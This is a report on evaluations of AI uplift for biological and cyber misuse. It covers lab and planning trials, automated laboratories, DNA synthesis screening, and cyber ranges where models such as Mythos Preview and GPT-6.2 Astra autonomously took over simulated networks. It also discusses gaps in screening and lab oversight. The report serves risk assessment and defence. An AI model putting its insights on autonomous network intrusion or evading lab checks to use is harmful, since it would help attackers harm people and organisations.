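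Before any lab work, people doing this task have to work out which of the available DNA pieces to join and by what method, which they can do entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people with models as choosing correctly, because the right pieces were among those they requested. Only 12 finished the task, so most of the failures appeared to happen at the bench.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 77 people, 60 had requested materials, 33 had used the right pieces, 29 had also used a suitable method, and 12 had succeeded.

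Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 began lab work with a plan that could not have worked, and 17 had a workable plan. Among everyone with a workable plan, 41% succeeded, about twice the 21% that the earlier count implied.

The models caused much of this trouble. They often gave incorrect advice about a problem that involved no physical skill, and they answered vague or poorly written questions badly. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often produced wrong sequences, and that people with models requested their first materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. As Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had warned, a beginner could not tell that the advice was wrong and might spend days following it.

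Rodriguez and colleagues call 41% the highest the bench success rate could be, because those who chose the right pieces may have been more careful or more able than the rest. In that case, the others would have failed more often even with a good plan. Practical difficulties remained, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still did not finish. These counts cover only the group with models. The internet group did about as well on the task, which suggests that the models' advice was no more useful here than what people found by searching.

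Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and handle low-quality questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. Their evidence concerns only the newer models' advice, since no beginner has yet followed it in this laboratory. The findings also support a position that SecureBio already held, but anyone can compare a list of chosen DNA pieces with the right answer, so that part of the analysis depends little on the analyst's views.

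As a rough estimate, if all 60 people who requested materials had gone to the bench with a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. Even if this also doubled the share who completed all three core tasks, to about 10%, a repeat of the trial with the same number of people would probably still find no significant difference from the internet group's 6.6%. The forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of people with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. They made these predictions after seeing the 2025 results but before Rodriguez and colleagues published the new analysis.

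### A laboratory with experts on hand

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States that gave participants even more support. The participants were ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five had OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet, and five had the internet alone. Over about three days, they tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. The researchers provided every material the task needed, and an expert gave brief help to anyone who was stuck.

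Three of the five people with the model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. A difference at least that large in the model's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The paper reports that, after a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had succeeded, but it describes only one further success in the group without the model, which would make two. Either way, at least two of the five people without the model could do the task, and expert help may have hidden some of the difference between the groups.

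The pilot is more useful for the researchers' observations of participants. In preliminary work, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could use sound and video, expecting beginners to prefer being shown things. Participants found it distracting and went back to text. It also kept generating instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model seemed to fix that problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

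Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that the equipment in a trial should match the threat model. A trial meant to represent a poor attacker working alone is not very informative if participants use expensive machines. They suggest giving participants limited time or incomplete supplies, which would make the task harder for the internet group and show whether a model helps people cope with shortages. Such a trial would test whether advice can substitute for materials or equipment as well as for training, which neither laboratory trial was designed to do.

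### Trials on a computer

Models help beginners much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems. Ten participants without scientific training alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked under just one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

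Participants answered correctly a little over 17% of the time with models and about 5% of the time without them, so accuracy was about three and a half times as high with models. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement, and Chan and colleagues repeat the figure, but it is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, beginners with models scored 28%, experts scored 22%, and beginners without models scored 5%. But on most of the tests where Zhang and colleagues could compare them, the best models did better alone than beginners using models did. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% alone, while beginners using models scored 25%. The beginners had added errors of their own or rejected good answers. They were also overconfident, and those with models were right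 about 45% of the time when they said they were completely sure. In a laboratory, such a mistake can waste a week and some of the materials.

In one task, a long virology problem, the models gave no clear advantage. Participants with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that contained the key information, so the result suggests that much of the models' value elsewhere lay in finding or recalling the right source. The evidence is less reliable, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

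The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether people could write instructions for an experiment. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus (95% range 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people who had only the internet. How much this matters depends on how many people succeeded without a model, because an increase from 10% to 34% and an increase from 50% to 82% both multiply the odds by about 4.7.

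The institute scored plans on a ten-point scale, where anything below five lacked an essential component, and checked some AI-written plans in a real laboratory. That check shows that a competent scientist could follow those plans, but not that the people who asked for them could. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* also quotes the institute's internal studies as finding that “novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks” when they have a model. Without a comparison group, such a finding cannot show uplift, because some of Active Site's participants also succeeded with only the internet.

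### Trials of complete plans

In other trials, people plan an entire attack on paper. These trials come closest to covering every step, but nobody carries out the plans. In RAND's 2024 study, 15 teams planned biological attacks, and the models they could use dated from the summer of 2023.

Before the release of a new model, Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran a much larger study, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 527 people with little expertise to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. The 139 people in the biology part had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Some participants used the model from the start, some did not use it, and some used it only to revise a plan they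 had written without it. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

Gupta and colleagues counted a model's help as "material uplift" only if, on at least one measure, it raised scores both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. Each increase had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. Of the four fields, only the radiological one showed material uplift; biology did not. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and in a second round of tests the model no longer exceeded the limits.

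In biology, specialists rated the instructions in 19% of the model-assisted plans as at least as good as an expert's, but they gave the plans an average chance of only about 7% of delivering a weapon. One would expect this gap if good instructions solve only part of the problem. However, both numbers are specialists' judgements of written plans, and the forecasts of Active Site's trial showed that experts can badly misjudge what beginners will manage to do.

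Unusually, the study set a budget for its imaginary attacker. The biology scenario assumed one person with $7,500, and participants had to plan how to get materials and equipment within that limit. Specialists could judge whether a plan looked affordable, but nobody tried to buy anything.

Anthropic has run smaller planning trials for several generations of its Claude models. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. This finding contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues criticise such studies for their small size, sometimes only eight to ten participants, and point out that most tested only one model at a time.

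Later Anthropic trials included biologists with doctorates. In the company's late 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5, experts with the model did 1.97 times as well on a written virus-reconstruction task as experts with only the internet. In its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, the average scores were 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without, on a scale where 1 is a perfect plan. Reviewers found faults in even the best plans and judged none of them fully workable. Anthropic has since released newer models, so these scores do not describe its strongest current systems.

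The table sets out what participants had in each study and what the researchers left out.

| Study | What participants had | What the study left out | Result in biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site trial | Equipped laboratory, all materials, clear goals | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, joining the tasks into one project | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
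| Los Alamos pilot | Laboratory, all materials, expert help when stuck | Obtaining materials, working without help | 3 of 5 succeeded at first attempt with a model, 1 of 5 without |
| Zhang and colleagues | Computer, written problems, up to 13 hours | All physical work | About 17% correct with models, 5% without |
| UK AI Security Institute | Computer, a plan to write | Participants carrying out their plans | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible plan |
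| Gupta and colleagues | Computer, scenario with a fixed budget | Buying anything or carrying out the plan | No material uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Computer, doctorate in biology | Carrying out the plan | Average score 0.64 with the model, 0.37 without |

The studies differ in too many ways to show that AI helps with thinking but not with doing. They used different models, and a person can answer one test question correctly and miss the next, while a laboratory project fails if any essential part is wrong. In the transcript study, nearly half of the failures in DNA assembly began with a wrong choice at a computer, which further weakens the conclusion that AI helps only with thinking. Gupta and colleagues also found little benefit in biology, although nobody had to touch any equipment. The written studies do show that beginners with models can give much better answers to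 well-defined questions.

### Trained people at the bench

The laboratory trials in the table tested beginners, and the trials with experts involved only written work. Neither kind measures how much a model helps trained people with physical work.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a 2024 written trial with biologists and students, found that GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither increase was statistically significant.

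In Active Site's trial, participants with more experience in biology did not benefit more from the models when growing cells. But nearly all participants had very little experience, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about professionals.

The transcript study shows why it is hard to guess how much models would help experts. A trained biologist would probably have noticed that the models had recommended the wrong DNA pieces, and so lost less time to bad advice, but they could also have chosen the right pieces without a model. Any benefit to experts would have to come from help with problems they find difficult, which a trial of routine tasks would not measure.

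Ordinary research provides some indirect evidence. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. These scientists already have equipment, materials and colleagues. If AI still speeds up their reading and analysis more than their experiments, laboratory time may limit them more than knowledge does. However, the report describes everyday use of AI and does not compare randomly chosen groups, so it cannot give a figure for uplift.

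### Why trials fall behind the models

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. In an account published by METR, a researcher who helped run the trial compares this with the cost of two biology benchmarks, about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A benchmark is cheap to run again on a new model, but models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks within months, after which the benchmark can no longer rule out danger. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so letting participants use one more model adds little to the total.

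Time was therefore a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year. They had to design and test the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants who could come in five days a week. METR's author thinks a permanent team could work faster, and he proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether benchmarks are still informative. Companies often release a model only days or weeks after finishing it, and four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial.

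His proposal assumes that a company can strengthen its safeguards if a trial finds a problem after release. The company can do this for a model that it runs on its own servers, but not for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

He also warns that trials may underestimate what models can do outside them, because participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and other companies may later build tools that make the same model more useful. But the trial did measure how often beginners succeed without AI help, which researchers had not known and experts had disagreed about widely. If models raise that rate in a later trial, researchers will know what the increase starts from.

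## Whether laboratory work and materials can be bought, automated or screened

Active Site gave the beginners in its trial a stocked laboratory and had them do the laboratory work themselves. Outside a trial, people have to find their own laboratory, but they may be able to have a company or a robot do the work. If that became easy, it would matter much less that so few beginners succeed at laboratory work. They would still need materials, including custom-made DNA, which suppliers can refuse to sell them.

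### Laboratories for hire

Customers of a *cloud laboratory* send instructions over the internet, machines and staff carry out the experiment, and the laboratory sends back the data. An automated laboratory uses similar machines but may serve only the university or company that owns it. Contract research firms have done experiments for paying customers for decades, but the option of giving instructions as computer code, which language models write well, is newer.

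Cloud laboratories mainly serve companies and universities. Their operators must follow the same laws on dangerous organisms and exports as other laboratories, but otherwise largely decide for themselves which customers to accept. An operator can learn something about who a customer is from the contract and payment, but much less about what the customer intends to do.

For now, cloud laboratories can do only a narrow range of work, which limits misuse as well as research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, interviewed experts for its *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026). They said that cloud laboratories could automate particular procedures but could not switch between tasks as a human researcher does. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes the best-known demonstration, in which the company connected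 its GPT-5 model to a commercial cloud laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. According to NTI, the model designed and ran 36,000 experiments. Those were variations on one procedure, whereas making a biological weapon would require completing several different procedures in order.

### What AutoDNA did and what people did

AutoDNA, an automated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, covers more of that range. *Nature* published its builders' paper on 4 November 2026. According to the Chinese news report *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (Jiang, 2026), experts usually configure the instruments in such laboratories and fix the procedure in advance, and AI helps only with separate parts such as the literature search. AutoDNA's builders instead gave each instrument a plain-language description and a standard set of commands, so that a model could work out what the instrument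 does and how to use it. AI agents then divided the work among themselves, searching the literature, choosing materials, designing the experiment, writing the code, running the machines, analysing the results and revising the plan.

The agents coordinated more than 20 types of instrument, according to EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong's AutoDNA Coordinates Work* (2026). Their DNA yields were comparable to experts', and running several procedures at once made the work 3.2 times faster. In the longest demonstration, the system used 11,382 hardware operations to store a digital message in DNA and read it back without error.

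If any single failure ended a run of that length, and failures were independent, the machines could fail no more than about once in 16,000 operations to have an even chance of finishing. AutoDNA did not have to be that reliable on its own, because people were there to help when equipment broke down.

According to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, people also built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, refilled supplies and interpreted some of the results. All the demonstrations used DNA and related molecules, and none involved handling cells or animals. Keeping cells alive was one of the core tasks in Active Site's trial, so AutoDNA has not yet automated everything the beginners in that trial had to do.

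The paper also provides no evidence about novices, because it doesn't compare the results of untrained people requesting experiments from AutoDNA with those of people working by hand. Turner points out that the person requesting an experiment may not need expertise, but the system still depends on other people's. In Collins's terms, the machines replace bodily skill, but the group that built the laboratory still holds the knowledge of how to keep the whole of it running. An outsider could benefit from that knowledge only if the group gave them access.

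### Plans from a model, work by people or robots

OpenAI has tested a simpler arrangement, in which a model proposes changes to a procedure and scientists carry them out. *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 tried to improve a routine, harmless procedure for getting bacteria to copy a piece of DNA. After each round, the scientists gave GPT-5 the best results and it proposed new variations. The final version produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original from the same amount of DNA.

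Most of that gain came from a simple change to one half of the procedure, which alone raised efficiency 36-fold. The more original change, to the other half, raised it 2.6-fold. In the early rounds the scientists measured each variation only once, and when they retested the eight best, many had smaller effects than before. The 79-fold figure is more reliable because it held up in repeated experiments. Supplies also limited the model, because the scientists postponed any proposal that needed chemicals they did not have on hand.

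Trained scientists did the bench work here. A 79-fold gain in yield would matter a great deal to someone whose only problem was low yield, but it would do little for a beginner who could not complete the procedure at all, so the figure does not measure danger.

Red Queen Bio also worked with a robotics company on a robot that turns instructions in ordinary English into physical actions. Researchers compared the standard procedure with an early improved version, both by hand and with the robot. The improvement raised the yield 2.39-fold for people and 2.13-fold for the robot, but the robot's yields were about ten times lower with both procedures. Such a robot can already help a company tell which of two procedures is better, even though it is a poor way to make the product.

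Many laboratory robots take instructions in code, not plain English, and few biologists have the combination of skills needed to write it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from SecureBio and Active Site, includes a task in which AI models write code to make a low-cost robot join pieces of DNA. The code is then checked in a simulator. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored perfectly in all ten runs. Nine human experts, who had up to five hours each, averaged 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect. All had a doctorate or similar experience in biology and at least two years of programming in the language the robot uses.

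Liu and colleagues then tried the task on a real robot with an older model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which succeeded in all three attempts. The model had the manufacturer's instructions for a commercial kit. A human assistant showed it pictures of the equipment, told it where the materials were, and passed on error messages until the program ran, but did not write or correct the code. People did the laboratory work that confirmed the result. Together, the model and robot replaced a programmer and someone doing the work by hand, but only for one well-documented step in a machine already set up for it.

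The real robot worked more often than the simulated one. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model did not always check its code in the simulator, while in the laboratory it kept receiving error messages until the code ran. A slowly dying culture may not produce an error as obvious as that of a program that fails to start.

### Reading results and choosing the next experiment

Even a laboratory with perfect robots would need a person or a model to interpret its results. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent must interpret raw experimental data. According to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, many earlier tests used charts and images selected for scientific papers, which leave out much of the ambiguity of daily laboratory work. The new tasks are therefore closer to what a struggling researcher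 would show a model. Like the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, however, they begin after somebody has recorded what happened.

Models seem better at reading results than at deciding what to do about them. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is not the older LAB-Bench, tested agents on 20 decision points that Gamow Labs, a company that develops AI for biology, took from real records of drug discovery and genomics work. Agents received the records available at each point and were asked for the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The criteria depended on what the original laboratory had decided, so an agent could lose marks for a reasonable alternative. Each agent also tried each task only once.

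Reilly and colleagues report that a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that an agent had the knowledge it needed. An experienced biologist could supply the hint, but a beginner probably could not, which supports the argument that experts will benefit from these models first. The need for a hint may be temporary, because the knowledge is already in the model.

OpenAI has begun to test all these abilities together. The system card for GPT-6.2, which reports the company's safety tests, includes an exercise by Sequitur Research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes it at length. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design a way to check its work. The task represented several weeks of laboratory work. The model had to operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret data, without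 guidance once it had started.

The exercise assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility and support the model could call on, so its results apply more to a model inside a major research institute than to one advising someone in a garage. A simulation also contains only the problems its designers thought to include, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's examples of failed transfers between laboratories mostly involve problems nobody had written down. OpenAI called the evaluation exploratory and had not yet decided what result would be worrying. SecureBio's separate assessment, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found that the model's results on biology benchmarks were better than earlier models' in some respects and worse in others, with no distinct step change.

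### Checks on DNA orders

Skilled people and robots can do little without materials. One of the most important is DNA made to order, and synthesis screening is a check on these orders. Software compares the ordered sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms, and a specialist reviews any match. The company making the DNA also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. It can then fill the order, ask questions, refuse or tell the authorities.

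Many large suppliers screen voluntarily. Several of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, whose members agree to screen both orders and customers. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That figure is a poor measure of protection, because a person with harmful intent can look for a supplier that does not screen. Screening also costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less. Both problems are reasons to make screening compulsory.

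Laws on screening have developed slowly. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework told government-funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. It also covered manufacturers of machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. In February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would require suppliers to screen orders and verify customers' identities. NTI still described the American system as voluntary that spring, and considered it unclear whether the bill would advance in the following 6 to 18 months.

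The European Commission proposed a similar duty in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, but the proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it. The United Kingdom published guidance in October 2024 that asked suppliers and buyers to take part in screening but did not require it. All three approaches use the same two checks, so a supplier should find it easier to follow several sets of rules at once. The forecasters who expected screening and closed models to remove most of the added risk from AI assumed that screening was already mandatory in the major economies.

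Tests have found gaps in the screening software, and developers have repaired some of them. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, examined four tools that developers had recently updated to handle AI-designed proteins better. Two already detected more than the American framework specifies, and upgraded versions of the other two also improved. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, still considers it urgent to develop other methods. NTI reports that some analysts criticize the Senate bill for relying on comparisons with known dangerous sequences and would rather screen for what a sequence does. Current proposals recommend research into that approach.

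A repair of this kind can reach every supplier that uses the software within weeks, which is unusually fast for a physical defence, but it has no effect at suppliers that do not screen. Automated laboratories could also make screening harder, because one of AutoDNA's demonstrations was making DNA. If more laboratories make their own, checks at the point of sale will miss a growing share of it, and screening will have to move to the machine or to the laboratory's own approval process. The American framework took an early step in that direction by including machine manufacturers.

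### Restricted software

Some developers of specialised biological AI tools also try to control who gets them by publishing a description but keeping the program private. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, tested whether AI agents could rebuild such tools. For each of three tools, agents received the training data, limited computing time, and either the scientific paper describing the tool or only its abstract. On the chosen measures, the best agent matched two of the tools, including one whose owner has never released it. No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex one. Each attempt cost about $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool.

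The measures covered only selected functions, so a copy that matched the original's score may still have been worse in other ways. Agents may also have remembered parts of the two public tools from their training, though this is less likely for the private tool, whose code is unpublished. On that tool, agents with only the abstract did about as well as agents with the full paper, which suggests that leaving details out of a paper gives little protection. Keeping the data private might give more, but Muthupandiyan and colleagues supplied the data every time, so their results don't show whether it would. A rebuilt tool still produces only a computer design, which someone has to make and test.

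### Whether automation makes checks easier

Automation could weaken the largest barrier that uplift trials have found. If a laboratory accepts requests in ordinary language, the person making them does not need manual skill or years of practice. NTI expects that within two to five years, laboratories may run continuous cycles in which AI designs something, machines test it and the results improve the AI. It thinks this could remove the need for bench expertise, which now limits who can turn a design into a working biological system. But the same report calls the gap between AI's abilities on a computer and physical laboratory work a significant constraint.

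The same change can also move work to places where someone can refuse it. A cloud laboratory knows who its customers are, keeps records and can stop an experiment, whereas nobody oversees a person working alone at home. Unlike a DNA supplier, it sees the procedure as well as the materials. Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, worried that the people who set up an experiment are then "not in the loop". In response, Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's builders, told *Nature*'s news service that such a laboratory would need its own biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and a way to pause experiments.

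AutoDNA tests its code in a simulation before running it. This catches errors such as measuring a sample before it is in the machine, but a harmful experiment could still pass. James Zou makes this distinction between operational safety and biosecurity in a commentary that Turner quotes, and he recommends that laboratories screen experiments before carrying them out. Turner adds that evaluators should test the complete system, including whether its screening catches prohibited requests. Screening will face the same difficulty that Narayanan and Kapoor described for chatbots, which is that one request often reveals little about its purpose. But a laboratory can ask for more information and wait for an answer, and legitimate customers are used to such questions and delays.

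Even good customer checks may not make up for removing the barrier of doing bench work by hand. In an invented example, a person has a 5% chance of completing the work by hand and an 80% chance if a cloud laboratory does it, and can still try by hand if the laboratory refuses.

| Situation | Chance of completing the bench work |
|---|---|
| No cloud laboratory | 5% |
| Cloud laboratory accepts everyone | 80% |
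| It refuses half of harmful requests | 42.5% |
| It refuses 95% of them | 8.8% |
| It refuses 95%, and reports to the police stop half of those refused | 6.4% |
| It refuses 95%, and reports stop everyone refused | 4% |

In this example, even a laboratory that turns away 19 in 20 harmful requests leaves the danger higher than before, because the people it refuses are no worse off than they were at the start. The danger falls below its original level only when refusals also lead to investigation. Governments therefore have a reason to require reports as well as checks, and to make sure somebody reads the reports. The calculation leaves out the benefits of cheaper research, which could include better vaccines and tests.

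The argument for concentration applies only to machines that someone else controls. The state-supported scientists in Anthropic's five cases would probably use their own institutions' equipment, and an institution that approves of the work has no reason to block it. Robots are also becoming cheap enough for a small laboratory to buy. The owner can run one without anyone's permission, so the seller of the materials may be the only outsider who could notice what the robot is being used for.

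## What software attacks need besides a model

Breaking into a computer system requires no laboratory, and the attacker does not have to order materials that a supplier might refuse to sell. People often conclude that digital harm has no gate, so that anyone who can use a capable enough model can do damage. It's true that most of the barriers in biology are missing here, but an attacker still needs several things the model doesn't provide:

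- software that connects the model to tools, so that its text turns into action on a computer;
- a way in, such as a working password or an unrepaired flaw;
- someone to choose the targets and make use of what the attack obtains, which for a criminal usually means turning it into money;
- defenders who are slow to repair weaknesses or to notice an intruder.

The last item on the list is unusual because the victim supplies it. Sellers cannot withhold it from an attacker, but the victim can remove it by acting faster.

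### How tools change what a model can do

A language model on its own only produces text. If asked how many files are on someone's computer, it can guess or explain how to count them. For it to find the real number, someone has to connect it to a program that runs the commands it writes and sends back the output. The model reads the output, writes its next command, and so on until the task is finished. The program may also store notes for the model or set several copies of it to work on different parts of a task. Developers call such a program *scaffolding* or a *harness*.

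A harness lets an unchanged model attempt a step, check the result and try again if it failed. Retrying can make success much more likely in a task with many steps. In the earlier example of a three-step task, allowing up to ten tries at each step raised the chance of success from 1% to 58%.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to estimate how much such additions improve a model. They measured each improvement by how much more computing power would have been needed in training to achieve it. If a model trained with an amount C of computing power performs as well with the addition as a model without it trained with a larger amount C′, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′ divided by C.

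One example is Toolformer, a small model whose developers trained it to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. On these tests, learning to use tools therefore helped Toolformer more than a 20-fold increase in training computing power would have, and the extra training took only about 0.1% as much computing power as the original training.

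Most of the additions Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain of more than five, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They estimated that the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000. Because far more people can afford to improve a model than to train one, they suggested that companies apply safeguards before a model reaches a level considered dangerous.

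These estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' published results. Each gain also applies only to particular tests; a calculator, for example, helps with arithmetic but not with writing. Some additions made the model about 100 times as expensive to run. The models are long out of date, but in 2026 researchers found a similar effect in tests of computer attacks.

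In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the American consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 American and Chinese models attack a realistic company network. Each model controlled its own computer and issued commands one at a time, with no harness. The final score was the average of a score for finding software flaws and a score for how far the model got into the network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos came first with 80, and the same company's Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13. Sonnet rivalled Mythos when Booz Allen gave it an attack harness.

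The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes this as closing a gap of 67 points. That may overstate the effect, because half of the score comes from finding flaws, on which Sonnet had scored zero, and Booz Allen describes harnesses mainly as a way to keep a model on course through a long operation. The Next Web also notes that Booz Allen published the index alongside a product for disrupting AI attackers, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger.

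Another test shows that connecting a model to tools is not always enough. *Beyond Automation* (2026) connected a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to Claude Code, a widely used program that lets a model work on a computer. Working alone, the model failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine in the target network. An earlier version of it had scored slightly higher than Sonnet 5 in Booz Allen's index. The results do not conflict, because the two networks were different and Claude Code is a general-purpose program. They suggest that the benefit of tools depends on the harness and the target as well as on the model.

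### Simulated networks and their defenders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' computer-security skills since 2023. Its simplest tests are puzzles in which a model must find a weakness in a small system and retrieve hidden text. By late 2025, models solved about half of the apprentice-level puzzles, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, the first version of Mythos solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

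AISI also tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete alone. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends.

A real attack combines many skills, while a puzzle tests only one, so AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where a model must complete a series of steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. In later tests, reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, it finished in six of ten. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system,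 which it had previously failed to do, in three of ten attempts.

Small improvements at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a chain this long. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need about a 96.3% chance of success at each one to finish three times in ten, and about 98.4% to finish six times in ten.

However, AISI had supplied two things that an attacker would need besides a model, which were access to the network and the absence of active defenders. The range also lacked the defensive software that companies often have, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

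AISI's latest range, Zero Energy, partly answers these objections. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. An American security firm helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that nobody deliberately left a route through it. The two OpenAI models in the title took control of the protected part of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

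In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that the typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Running costs that low would stop very few attackers.

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to alarms. In 15 hours a security team might notice and stop an attack or miss it completely, and this test cannot show which is more likely. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a network security feature that did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. On the other hand, Zorz reports that a larger budget, better scaffolding or a person guiding the model could have improved the results.

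| Test | What the models had at the start | Defences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Access to the network | No active defenders | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts, and later 6 of 10 |
| Booz Allen's network | A stolen employee login in one version, no login in the other | Security logs and intrusion sensors | Only Mythos took control without a login |
| Zero Energy | Access to the network but no login | Automated protection, with nobody responding | Two models succeeded in every completed run, and one never did |

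The harder version of Booz Allen's test is the most informative about the need for a way in, because the models had to find one themselves. About two thirds of the 18 models reliably got into the network without a login, but most of those stalled before they could take it over. Getting in was less of an obstacle than taking control afterwards, at least on that network.

### Which stage AI makes cheaper

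A model's high test score does not show how much the model would save an attacker. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposes a way to estimate this. An evaluator starts with a varied set of typical attacks, breaks each one into stages and looks for bottlenecks, which the framework defines as stages that are especially hard for attackers and so give defenders a better chance to stop them. To help identify bottlenecks, the researchers asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past attacks. The evaluator then considers whether the skills a model has shown in tests would make the costly stages easier.

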